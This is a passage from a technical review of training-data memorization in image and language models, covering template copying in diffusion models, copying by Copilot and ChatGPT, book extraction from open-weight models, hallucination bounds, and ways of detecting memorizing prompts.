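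The link between phrases and pictures is usually many-to-many. Several T-shirt phrases led to the same templates, and one phrase could lead to several templates, depending on the seed. Some outputs mixed sources, such as a person with a tattoo from one photograph and hair from another. Others showed a template with a small change, such as a different potted plant in the same place. The researchers had 70 volunteers compare outputs with their suspected sources, and the volunteers' judgments supported the researchers'.

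Some templates also appeared with the wrong product, such as a background from T-shirt listings behind a tank top. The shops reuse photographs across products, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had moved the background or learned it from a tank-top listing.

They tested this by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on pictures they had made themselves. They photographed a coffee mug next to a phone in three positions and pasted simple patterns over part of each photograph. The fine-tuned model reproduced these templates exactly. They then repeated the experiment with three professionally made mock-ups and more realistic designs. This time the model produced no exact template copies, but it still blended the templates and reproduced some objects.

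When asked for a tea cup, the fine-tuned model produced backgrounds that resembled the coffee-mug pictures in color and texture, even though its new training data contained no tea cups. The cups also appeared from above, an angle that none of the mug pictures had. A template can therefore spread to a related prompt that it was never paired with in training. The paper gives no counts for these experiments, so they show that the effect exists but not how strong it is.

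The study also does not report what share of all generated images contained a template. A side experiment allows a rough estimate for the 43 phrases known to give templates. With three seeds per phrase, 28 of them produced at least one template. If every phrase had the same chance of producing a template, it would be about 30% per image. The true chances surely differ between phrases, but the result suggests that many of them produce a template only some of the time.

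### Many stored pictures behind one prompt

When the prompt is a training caption, the picture the model returns may also depend on the seed. Di, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, generated images from 500 prompts already known to trigger copying in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They compared each output with the training pictures for all 500 prompts, except two pictures that were no longer online, whereas earlier work had usually compared each output only with the training picture paired with its prompt.

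They also split each image into foreground and background. If two whole images are similar enough, their method counts the output as an exact copy. If not, it compares the two foregrounds, and then the two backgrounds. It can therefore distinguish a copied armchair in a new room from a copied wall behind a new armchair. This is useful because copying a plain background does much less harm than copying a person or an artwork.

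With five images per prompt, many prompts matched more than one training picture, and with twenty, one prompt matched 17 different ones. Di and colleagues sorted the prompts into 12 groups with similar wording and found that prompts in the same group tended to draw on the same set of pictures. One group consisted of captions from the carpet company Shaw Floors. Six of its prompts gave nearly the same pictures in the same order when run with the same seeds.

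This is close to how a perfectly fitted model behaves, where the seed only determines which training item the path ends on. A prompt of this kind reproduces training pictures on many or most tries without collapsing onto a single one. If it matched 17 pictures equally well, each would come up on about 6% of tries.

Like *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization*, *The Null Is the Hard Part* (Majhi and Bagchi, 2026) found that known trigger prompts copy less consistently than their name suggests. Majhi and Bagchi tested 1,826 prompts from MemBench, a collection of prompts that trigger memorized pictures in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of the outputs, 39 (2.1%) were pixel-level copies, and these reproduced 5 of the 61 pictures behind the prompts. Most of the other copying was of the layout, and for some pictures only about 7% of the outputs passed the usual test for a copy.

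Checking only whether a prompt reproduces the picture it originally captioned can miss the copying altogether. Majhi and Bagchi generated 1,576 images with Stable Diffusion 2 from prompts that other researchers had listed as memorized. They found no reliable case of a prompt reproducing its own picture, yet 1,184 of the images (75%) copied some picture on the list of candidates. When they tested for shared templates instead, 189 of 197 prompts passed.

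### Characters that the prompt doesn't name

Some vague prompts return a famous character rather than a particular picture. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, found that the keywords "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Nintendo's Mario. They tested both image and video generators, which could produce well-known characters from prompts that didn't name them.

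In January 2024, the AI researcher Gary Marcus and the artist Reid Southen reported similar results for Midjourney and DALL·E 3. Their article, *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, shows recognizable characters from films, television and video games that they generated with Midjourney. Southen says in Science News Explores' *Does AI steal art or help create it?* that the single word "screencap" produced Spider-Man, Elsa from *Frozen* and scenes from video games. According to Open Future's *Copyright has a discovery problem* (2024), some images from generic prompts also closely resembled frames from popular films.

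The prompt "Videogame, plumber" resembles the *Mona Lisa* case. It could describe many characters, but nearly all matching pictures in a web dataset will show Mario, and most people would probably expect him. Even if the user wanted an original plumber, a new drawing of Mario, like DALL·E 3's cycling Darth Vader, shows a recognizable character but isn't a memorized picture.

The prompt "screencap" is underspecified, since a frame from any film would fit it. According to Southen, the outputs varied, but only among a small number of very famous works. A near-copy of a film frame is regurgitation, and a popular film's official stills and trailer frames probably appear on many websites. That would make this another case of repetition in the training data, but nobody outside the two companies can check, because neither has published that data.

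### Thin coverage or many copies

Most of the copied pictures come from parts of the data with many records, so sparse coverage does not explain these results. The 107 pictures that Carlini and colleagues recovered were among the most duplicated in the dataset, and T-shirts and phone cases are among the most heavily photographed products on the web.

The effective count is one both for a lone accordion photograph and for a thousand copies of a single picture, so it can't distinguish the two situations. For templates, the count depends on whether we compare the part that varies. Suppose "Unisex T-Shirt" matches 1,000 shop pictures, made by printing 200 designs on each of five stock photographs. If we compare whole pictures, the effective count is 1,000 and we would expect varied outputs. If we ignore the printed design, the count is five. The model may then produce a new design every time,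 but always on one of the same five people.

Two prompts that name a person show the same difference without any template. The prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" returned her Wikipedia profile picture, but when Carlini and colleagues entered "A Photograph of Barack Obama", they got a clearly recognizable picture of him that was not close to any training image. This is probably because the web has thousands of different photographs of Obama but few of Lotz, one of which many sites reuse.

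The effective count can't predict copying on its own, because it ignores how often the network trains on each item. This frequency mattered in the searches of released models, as it did in the small experiments. Exact copies mostly disappeared when developers removed duplicates, and only three isolated pictures were reproduced, all by Imagen. So the premise that vague prompts collapse because the data are thin is right if "thin" means few distinct items, but mostly wrong if it means few records.

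Nobody has directly tested a vague prompt whose only match in a large dataset is one isolated picture. Carlini and colleagues selected pictures by how unusual they looked, not by how few other pictures would fit a short prompt. An unusual picture can have a detailed caption, and an ordinary-looking one can be the only match for an odd prompt. To test this, researchers would need to search the captions for short phrases that occur only once, then generate many images from each.

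### How often vague prompts stay varied

Most prompts don't return copies. In the random sample of LAION captions, 98% of the outputs had no close match among the images searched. Majhi and Bagchi also generated one image from each of 2,365 ordinary captions, and only one output passed the usual test for a copy of the caption's own picture. That rate is low partly because they chose pictures they believed the model hadn't memorized, and because their test ignored copies of any other picture.

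The closest thing to a clean test of broad requests uses class labels, which are as vague as one-word prompts. Somepalli and colleagues took a publicly available diffusion model trained on ImageNet, which has about 1,000 pictures per label, and generated 1,000 images for each of 100 labels, such as "sea lion" and "peacock". They found no exact copies among these 100,000 images, so the model produced new pictures when a label had hundreds of distinct training pictures. The outputs came closest to training pictures for labels whose pictures all look alike, such as "theater curtain" and "bananas".

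Even among product phrases, which the researchers chose because they expected copying, 65 of 108 gave no template that they could identify. The true number is probably lower, since their search missed some templates. These phrases are also rare in real use. In two public collections of user prompts, Yarkoni and colleagues found them in 12,706 of 7.13 million Midjourney prompts (about 0.18%) and 818 of 1.8 million Stable Diffusion prompts (about 0.05%).

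Copying is common when a prompt does contain such a phrase. The researchers ran 35 of the shortest such prompts through their own pipeline, because the original images were no longer available. Fifteen produced a known template, including "Walter White wall mural", which names a television character and a product. Short prompts may well be the most likely to return a template, so this rate may not apply to all prompts with a product phrase.

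Newer models seem to copy less. Di and colleagues ran their 500 trigger prompts on Stable Diffusion 3 and found little copying in 2,500 images. Yarkoni and colleagues tried their phrases on Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux Schnell and Midjourney v6.1, and got recognizable templates from all three, but fewer than from older models. Midjourney's outputs usually differed from the source in small ways, although the prompt "Abstract Art Essential T-Shirt" still closely reproduced the original photograph.

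When the researchers gave Stable Diffusion 3.5 an Amazon product description for a round beach towel, with "Floral" or "Galaxy" added, the model no longer reproduced the stock photograph, but a person still appeared in the same distinctive pose. Someone who didn't already know the template from the older model would probably not have noticed the resemblance.

These comparisons favor the newer models, because every prompt came from a search of Stable Diffusion 1.4. A model trained on different data may have memorized different pictures under different phrases, as Di and colleagues acknowledge. Yarkoni and colleagues, for instance, found templates in DeepFloyd IF that they had not found in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The newest generators in these studies date from 2024, and most of the leading models from 2025 and 2026 don't have public training data to search for the originals.

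## Text and code models given little to go on

For a language model, the equivalent of an underspecified prompt is a short or empty context. The extreme case is a blank file in a code editor, which could become any program. Training data covers this context better than any other, because every file has a beginning. If models copied mainly because they had seen too few examples of a context, they should almost never copy when starting a blank file.

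A text or code model given little to go on can still copy a training example, because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Ordinary prose and code could continue in several ways at many points. If each token has a probability of 90%, a particular 100-token passage has a probability of about 0.003%. A text the model has memorized has far fewer such points, and at 99.9% per token, 100 tokens have a probability of 90%. Once the first few tokens match the opening of a memorized text, the model will usually continue it. A low sampling temperature makes the most likely opening even more likely. If two openings have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.25 raises the first to 84%.

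### Copilot and the blank file

In a study for GitHub (2021), Albert Ziegler measured how often the company's programming assistant, Copilot, copied the public code it had trained on. Nearly 300 employees had used an early version in their daily work, and Ziegler examined its 453,780 suggestions for Python code. A program found 473 that shared a run of at least 60 words or symbols with the training code, counting anything the user had already typed. Ziegler then discarded repeats, filler, standard lists such as the prime numbers, and snippets that nearly everyone writes the same way. This left 41 copies, or one in about 11,000 suggestions, which is one for every ten weeks that a person used the tool.

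Most of the copies came near the top of a file, where the code was still generic. In one case Copilot suggested starting an empty file with the GNU General Public License, a standard open-source license that appeared about 700,000 times in its training data. All 41 copied passages occurred in at least ten training files, and 35 occurred in more than a hundred. The program compared suggestions with all the training code, so it would also have caught a long passage that came from a single file, but it found none. This is stronger evidence for the role of repetition than most of the image searches, which started from pictures already known to be duplicated. Ziegler didn't rerun the same contexts, so the study doesn't show whether a blank file produced the license on every try.

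GitHub later changed Copilot to require a minimum amount of text in a file before it made suggestions. When GitHub (2023) announced a filter for copied code, it reported that under 1% of suggestions matched public code. Matches were very rare inside existing applications and much more common in empty or nearly empty files, and the matching code often appeared in dozens or hundreds of projects. The filter checks each suggestion against an index of public code and lets the developer block a match or see where it occurs. With such filters in place, the suggestions a user sees in a blank file no longer directly reflect what the model would produce.

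### Twenty-five jokes

In early 2023, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023, *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*) repeatedly asked ChatGPT for a joke, using ten wordings such as "I would love to hear a joke" and starting a new conversation each time. Of the 1,008 jokes they received, 917 were versions of the same 25, and the four most common made up half the total. The most common, which appeared 140 times, was about a scarecrow who won an award for being outstanding in his field. All 25 were existing jokes that an ordinary web search found word for word.

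The request did not collapse onto one joke, since the most common, about a scarecrow, came up only 14% of the time. By the effective-count formula, the outputs were as varied as a set of roughly a dozen equally common jokes. This resembles the carpet captions in Stable Diffusion, where the seed chose among a pool of stored pictures. Jentzsch and Kersting first suspected that OpenAI had built in a list of jokes, but the frequencies were too uneven for random picks from a list. When they asked for a joke about something specific, such as physics students, ChatGPT altered an old joke or produced a new one that was usually weaker.

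Newer models still repeat jokes. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists ten answers to "Tell me a funny joke" from a model fine-tuned in the standard way, and they contain only five different jokes. Four answers are about a chicken going to a séance, and three are the joke about atoms making up everything, which was also one of ChatGPT's top four in 2023. Fine-tuning with a different loss function gave more variety, including a duck that orders a beer and an alligator in a vest, but some of the new jokes have no discernible punch line.

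### Copying in ordinary answers

Jokes are an unusual case because people repeat them word for word. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) looked at everyday requests instead. They gave 3,696 prompts to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and searched the answers for strings of at least 50 characters that also occurred in ten terabytes of web text, a stand-in for the companies' undisclosed training data. Between 7% and 15% of the output was such strings, depending on the model. Changing the temperature made almost no difference.

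Requests for explanations produced three to ten times as much overlap as requests for creative writing. A request for a satire about bad coffee and a request for a tutorial on setting up an Nginx web server both leave the wording open, but the tutorial needs configuration code that thousands of people have already written in much the same way. So how open a request seems to its author is a poor predictor of copying in text as well as in images.

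A 50-character match may just be a stock phrase, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Aerni and colleagues therefore compared news articles about events before and after the models' training ended. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events, so shared phrasing can't account for all of it. People's answers to the same creative and explanatory prompts usually contained no matching string. Film reviews were the exception, because some reviewers had plagiarized. Of 135 human reviews with at least 80% overlap, 101 were copies of older reviews on the same site.

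Long copies were rare. About 2.5% of the answers contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. The longest included 1,024 characters of code in an Nginx tutorial and 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes. In some answers nearly all the text matched text on the web, but the matching passages came from several pages. Telling the models not to reproduce existing text reduced the average overlap (from about 16% to 6% for Meta's Llama 3.1 models), but matches of 600 to 700 characters still turned up.

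### The same idea in different words

Answers can also repeat one another without sharing long strings with the web. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests of the kind real users type. They scored pairs of answers for similarity of meaning, with 1 as the maximum. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

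Schaeffer and colleagues criticized Jiang and colleagues' baseline and measured a fairer one, using pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them passed 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the effect is real but smaller than it first appeared.

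Schaeffer and colleagues then asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human writers might do much the same. To check, the researchers paid people to answer a few such requests, but they dropped the comparison between people and models because they suspected that language models had written most of the replies.

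Countless texts use the idea of the river, and the models phrase it in many ways, so nothing here points to one source. A common explanation for the similar answers is that training on raters' preferences narrows them. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested this in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* on two open model families, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers released a version from each training stage. The answers were already very similar after the first stage, when the model learns from example requests and answers. Later preference training made them only a little more similar.

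Fortier and colleagues found the same narrowing in base models. When they gave the base version of Llama 3.1 8B the opening of a sentence about a metaphor for time, the completions varied and included a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same opening, 87% of the completions were about a river. The preference was already present in the base model and appeared when the text looked like a chatbot's reply.

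Their next experiment comes close to testing whether a prompt can collapse onto a single example. They fine-tuned the Llama base model on about a thousand examples, including one metaphor for each of five topics, and gave it the same instruction at test time as in training. If the added metaphor used the comparison the model already favored, that comparison rose to between 48% and 92% of answers, depending on the topic. If it used a food, such as time as a sandwich, the model never adopted it. For time, the model adopted the odd comparison only when the data contained five to seven copies of the example. A single example that matched the prompt exactly was therefore not enough to override the many metaphors about time that were presumably in the pretraining data. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the pretraining data had contained none.

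Karouzos and colleagues attribute more of the loss of variety to the fine-tuning examples. One version of OLMo 3 learned from the outputs of only two other models and lost 62% of its variety of meaning at the first stage. When its developers retrained that version on examples from a wider range of sources, it recovered a median of 40% of the loss. So the examples matter, even if they mostly bring out preferences the base model already has. A third version went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good outputs, and kept 93% of its variety.

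The wording of the answers helps distinguish narrowing from copying. On creative writing prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that their measure of variety in wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 after post-training, while their measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A model replaying stored stories would have repeated the words too. Comparing a chatbot with its base model is a less decisive test than it seems, because Fortier and colleagues found the same favored answers in both. Searching the training data, as Hamilton and Mimno did for their lighthouse stories, is a better test, but it requires an open model.

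### Two hundred books

Someone who has the text and can run the model can test this more directly by computing the probability of the exact next words. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) did this for 200 books and 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers are known to have used for training.

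They slid a window of 100 tokens through each book, ten characters at a time, which gives about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. The model received the first 50 tokens of a window as its prompt, and they calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly:

$$p_z = \prod_{t=51}^{100} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}).$$

A $p_z$ of 50% means that the model would reproduce the passage on about half of its tries. A passage counted as extracted if $p_z$ was at least 0.1%, and even that requires an average probability of about 87% for each of the 50 tokens.

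To check that the threshold was strict enough, they ran the test on books published after the models were trained. In *Great Big Beautiful Life* (2025), only the copyright notice and some popular quotations reached a probability of one in a quadrillion. Chance matches are therefore very unlikely to explain the results for the older books.

The table gives the share of two novels covered by passages that a model would reproduce with at least the stated probability. Both novels were in the training data of all three models.

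| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, at least 1% | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Most of the 200 books looked like *Sandman Slim* in most models. Llama 3.1 70B had also memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*, but its extraction rate was only about 0.6% on random passages from the whole collection. A model that had memorized one of the 200 books completely and none of the others would score 0.5%, so an author can learn almost nothing about a particular book from the average.

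The results also depend on how long the prompt is. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce passages covering about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A low figure for short prompts doesn't show that the model failed to store the book.

Given only "Mr. and Mrs. D", Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly exact copy of a whole *Harry Potter* book. Cooper and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and returns the most probable one it finds. Their program also inserted the next chapter heading whenever the model tried to stop at the end of a chapter. The result looks like a collapse because the prompt could begin many different sentences. But beam search gives the same output on every run by design, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary sampling would follow the book for 300 pages.

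### When the model invents an answer

Thin coverage in the training data can instead lead a model to give a different answer each time. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries, it gave three different wrong dates. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

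An old statistical argument predicts how common they should be. Suppose a dataset contains $n$ statements drawn at random, and statement $i$ has probability $p_i$. The expected number of statements that turn up exactly once is $\sum_i n p_i (1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Dividing by $n$ gives

$$\sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^{n-1},$$

which is also the chance that, after $n-1$ draws, the next one will be a statement not seen before. So the share of one-off statements in the data estimates how often new ones will appear. Statisticians call this the Good-Turing estimate. If half the posts about people's lunches report a lunch that no other post mentions, about half of future posts will report a new one too.

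Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applied this to language models. They call a model calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability have that same average probability in real text. A calibrated model must then produce unseen statements about as often as real writers do. But nothing in the data indicates which unseen lunches really happened, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so most of what it produces there is false. With probability at least 99% over the choice of training data,

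$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{share seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300 \times \text{number of facts}}{\text{number of possible falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The formula assumes that all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. This works for lunches, where the possible falsehoods are almost endless. For birthdays, which have 364 wrong dates for each right one, the third term alone is about 0.82, so the bound is very weak. Kalai and colleagues' later version has a much smaller correction for birthdays, and it also covers prompts and the answer "I don't know". Under that version, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of them wrong. In experiments, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that the strength of the relationship varied considerably with the model and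 the data, and the paper relied only on the relationship's general direction.

Post-training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that doesn't.

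They also note that a model could avoid errors by repeating random items from an error-free training set, but this model, the empirical distribution, would be a poor estimate of the language as a whole. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved a theorem based on this observation. They define a model's innovation as the probability it puts on statements outside its training data. A model can't hallucinate without innovation, and under assumptions close to Kalai and Vempala's, any innovation leads to hallucination with high probability. More training data doesn't remove the problem as long as the model still innovates. Choosing the bandwidth of a kernel density estimate involves the same trade-off between copying and inventing.

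Das and Srivastava count any statement that the source of the data could never produce as a hallucination. That is reasonable for birthdays, but someone who asks for a joke or a metaphor usually wants something new. If a birthday appears once in the data, the model could have answered correctly by copying the record. This is similar to Feldman's long-tail argument that rare labels have to be memorized one at a time. The model instead reproduces the form of the sentence and fills in a plausible date, because it has seen many birthdays but this one only once.

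Repetition pushes a model toward copying, as it did with Copilot's suggestions and the sandwich metaphor. Kalai and Vempala likewise see no statistical reason for a model to invent facts that appear several times in its training data, such as the titles of published papers. Models have invented titles anyway, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be one cause.

The number of copies alone doesn't determine what a model produces, though. In a preliminary check, Fortier and colleagues found that how often a comparison appeared in pretraining text didn't by itself predict which comparison a model would favor. Cooper and colleagues could extract 49.1% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* from Llama 3.1 70B, but only 3.9% and 5.8% from DeepSeek and Qwen models of about the same size. The DeepSeek and Qwen developers haven't disclosed whether they trained on the full text, so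 the gap could reflect differences in data, training or both.

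## Signs that predict or reveal a collapse

The number of copies of a training example doesn't by itself determine what a model will produce, so predicting a collapse requires other signs. Developers can check some of them in the data and the model before generating an image. Others appear in the network's calculations while it processes a prompt, or in the finished image.

### Before generation

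Most of the factors that matter have come up already, but guidance strength is new. Many image networks estimate the noise in a picture instead of the clean picture, which amounts to the same thing because subtracting one leaves the other. In each round, the program usually runs the network twice, once with the prompt $C$ and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and exaggerates the difference:

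$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon(x,\varnothing) + w\,\big[\varepsilon(x,C) - \varepsilon(x,\varnothing)\big].$$

Researchers call this classifier-free guidance. The guidance strength, $w$, is commonly set to 7.5. If the prompt pulls the image toward one stored picture, guidance multiplies that pull.

| Factor | Copying is more likely when | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Effective count | Few distinct items match the prompt | Firm in small models, where extra labels alone caused copying. Indirect in large models. |
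| Distance to the nearest other item | The matching item has no close neighbors | Proved for the optimal denoiser. Weak in large models: Imagen copied three isolated pictures and Stable Diffusion none. |
| Number of copies | The item occurs many times | Firm in small and large models, though large models don't return most repeated pictures. |
| Uniqueness of the caption | One caption always goes with one picture | Firm in small models. In Stable Diffusion, copied pictures were more likely to have a repeated caption. |
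| Guidance strength | The program exaggerates the prompt more | Moderate. Theory and tests on Stable Diffusion agree. |
| Model size | The network is wider | Firm in small models. Large models also differ in data and training. |
| Training time | The network trains longer on each item | Firm in small models. Large models also differ in data and size. |

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Broken Memories* that prompts which cause copying already move the image too far in each round, and that guidance amplifies this. Asthana and Belagiannis (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability*, describe an earlier experiment that left guidance out of the first rounds and switched it on later. This prevented copying because, by the time guidance started, the image had moved away from the stored picture and its nearest match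 was something else.

In *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2024) ran controlled tests of how repetition and training time affect memorization. They took sets of 2,500 and 6,000 portraits and repeated a tenth of each set 5, 10, 15 or 20 times. More repeats and longer training strengthened memorization, and the larger set was memorized less. But when they trained on sets of different sizes for the same number of passes, size made little difference.

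That last result seems to conflict with Gu and colleagues, who found far fewer copies with larger training sets after the same number of passes. But Gu and colleagues counted how often ordinary seeds produced a copy, whereas Ma and colleagues measured how easily one could find seeds that did. Ma and colleagues also trained for hundreds of passes, compared with 40,000 for Gu and colleagues.

People outside the company that trained a model can rarely check the signs in the first four rows of the table, because that requires the training data. They can still check the signs that appear during generation if they have access to the model.

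### The gap between two noise estimates

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, started from the observation that two different ordinary prompts run from the same seed often give pictures with a similar layout and colors. With prompts that trigger copying, the seed hardly matters, so the prompt must be contributing much more than usual.

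To measure that contribution, they start from random noise and run the network with the prompt and with an empty prompt. They subtract one noise estimate from the other and take the length of the difference. They repeat this in each of $T$ rounds and average:

$$g = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\|\varepsilon(x_t,C) - \varepsilon(x_t,\varnothing)\big\|.$$

A large gap $g$ suggests copying. Guidance already requires both estimates, so the measure adds almost no computation, and it doesn't require the training data.

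The optimal denoiser offers a reason why the gap works. At high noise, it predicts the average of the items that match the prompt, or the average of the whole dataset if the prompt is empty. The two noise estimates then differ by the distance between these averages, divided by the noise strength $\sigma$. Suppose the matching items vary as widely as the data as a whole, with standard deviation $s$ in each of $d$ dimensions. The typical gap is

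$$\frac{s}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{d}{N_{\text{eff}}}},$$

where $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective count. If only one picture matches, the gap is $s\sqrt{d}/\sigma$. With a thousand different pictures it is about 3% of that, and with 900 copies of one picture and a hundred others it is 90%. Real gaps never get as small as the formula allows, because the average dog photograph differs from the average web image. The formula also implies that the gap can't distinguish a picture that occurs once from a picture that occurs a thousand times.

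Wen and colleagues tested the measure on Stable Diffusion 1 with 500 prompts from Webster's list of known copies and 2,000 ordinary prompts. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen copying prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also report the share of copying prompts that the test catches when its threshold wrongly flags 1% of ordinary prompts.

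With one seed and only the first round, the AUC was 0.960, and the test caught 76% of copying prompts in 0.2 seconds. With four seeds and ten rounds, it caught 98% in 7.5 seconds. By comparison, a version of Carlini and colleagues' search for near-duplicates among finished images, using 16 images per prompt, caught 52% and took about 40 seconds.

Template copies tended to score lower than exact copies, since part of the picture still varies.

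The same measure can show which words cause the copying. Wen and colleagues adjusted the numbers that represent a prompt to shrink the gap, and recorded which words' numbers changed most. One prompt described a pair of mountain goats standing proudly, high in the Rocky Mountains. Changing "goats" to "sheep" and deleting the full stop prevented the copy, though a person reading the prompt would be unlikely to suspect the full stop. The model still made the copy when the Rocky Mountains became the Blue Ridge Mountains and "proudly, high" was deleted.

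Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 200 captioned pictures, each repeated 200 times, mixed with 120,000 others. Two of the repeated captions were "table" and "Portrait Of A Woman", and the fine-tuned model returned the repeated picture for both. Both prompts are very vague, so this is good evidence that heavy repetition can tie a generic request to one item. But they give examples rather than counts for these captions, and the prompts matched the training captions word for word.

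### Other signals from the same network

Asthana and Belagiannis point out that the length of the gap is a good signal only at high noise. The probability the model gives to noisy images peaks at likely images. At high noise, a peak curves about equally in every direction (isotropic), so one number describes how sharp it is. At low noise, a peak is steep in some directions and gentle in others (anisotropic), so a single length can miss a sharp direction.

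They therefore add a second reading, which compares directions. If the network already heads for the stored picture without the prompt, the prompt will push the same way, and the angle between the two will be small. Their score is

$$M = \gamma_1 \cos\!\big(\Delta_{\text{low}},\, s_{\text{low}}\big) + \gamma_2 \,\|\Delta_{\text{high}}\|,$$

where $\Delta$ is the change that the prompt makes, $s$ is the network's estimate without the prompt, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are weights. Both readings use the same pure noise. The program tells the network once that the noise level is very high and once that it is almost zero, and it never generates an image.

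The detection test used 500 copying prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 219 for version 2.0, and 500 ordinary prompts. The table gives the share of copying prompts caught at a 1% false alarm rate and the time taken for ten prompts.

| Method | Seeds | Version 1.4: caught | Version 1.4: time | Version 2.0: caught | Version 2.0: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 1 | 90% | 0.4 s | 74% | 0.8 s |
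| Asthana and Belagiannis | 1 | 94% | 1.1 s | 79% | 2.2 s |
| Wen and colleagues | 4 | 94% | 1.2 s | 88% | 2.7 s |
| Asthana and Belagiannis | 4 | 98% | 3.4 s | 89% | 7.3 s |

Their method had an AUC of 0.994 on version 1.4 with one seed and 0.999 with four. A third method, which measures the curvature more directly, was about as accurate but five to eight times slower. The simple gap caught 90% of copying prompts in this test and 76% in the test by Wen and colleagues. Both tests used one seed and 500 known copying prompts for Stable Diffusion 1, but they used different ordinary prompts, and the 1% threshold depends on those.

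Huang and colleagues detect copying while the image is being generated. With Stable Diffusion's default sampling program, copied images often had broken details, which they traced to sampling steps that were too large. They calculate the usual size of each step from about 50 ordinary generations, then flag a prompt if its step sizes differ from the usual by more than about three standard deviations. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the AUC was above 0.999. Checking and correcting the image added about 0.01 seconds.

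### Working back from a picture

Sometimes the question is about a particular picture, for example when a photographer wants to know whether a model has stored her work. Ma and colleagues start from the picture and look for the starting noise that produces it. They fit a Gaussian distribution, with its own mean $\mu_i$ and spread $\sigma_i$ for each number in the noise, such that samples from it make the model return the picture. Among distributions that do this, they look for the one closest to the ordinary random noise that users start from. The distance is

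$$\tfrac12 \sum_i \big(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - \ln \sigma_i^2 - 1\big).$$

A score of zero would mean that any seed returns the picture. Every restriction on the noise raises the score. Halving the spread of one noise value, for example, adds 0.32. For text-to-image models, the method also searches for suitable words, so nobody has to guess the prompt. The drawback is the computation required, since each picture needs its own optimization.

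They tested the measure on two models. A CIFAR-10 model had reproduced 99 training images in a million samples, and the measure separated these from 1,000 others with an AUC of 0.997. It caught 90% of the 99 images with a false alarm rate of 1%. Van den Burg and Williams's leave-one-out score had an AUC of 0.418, which is worse than guessing, so it is evidently a poor predictor of whether a model will reproduce an image.

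The Stable Diffusion 1.4 test compared 76 known copied pictures with 50 random ones. The measure caught 84% of the copied ones at a 1% false-alarm rate, which with only 50 random pictures effectively means no false alarms. When Ma and colleagues supplied the training captions, their measure, the gap and even the ordinary training loss all scored perfectly, so this was an easy test.

Ma and colleagues suggest that the score is lower without captions because the model may reproduce some pictures from other words but not from their own captions. Pruning a network to stop it from copying pictures in response to known prompts has a similar problem, because the pictures can remain in the network.

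### How much the test sets prove

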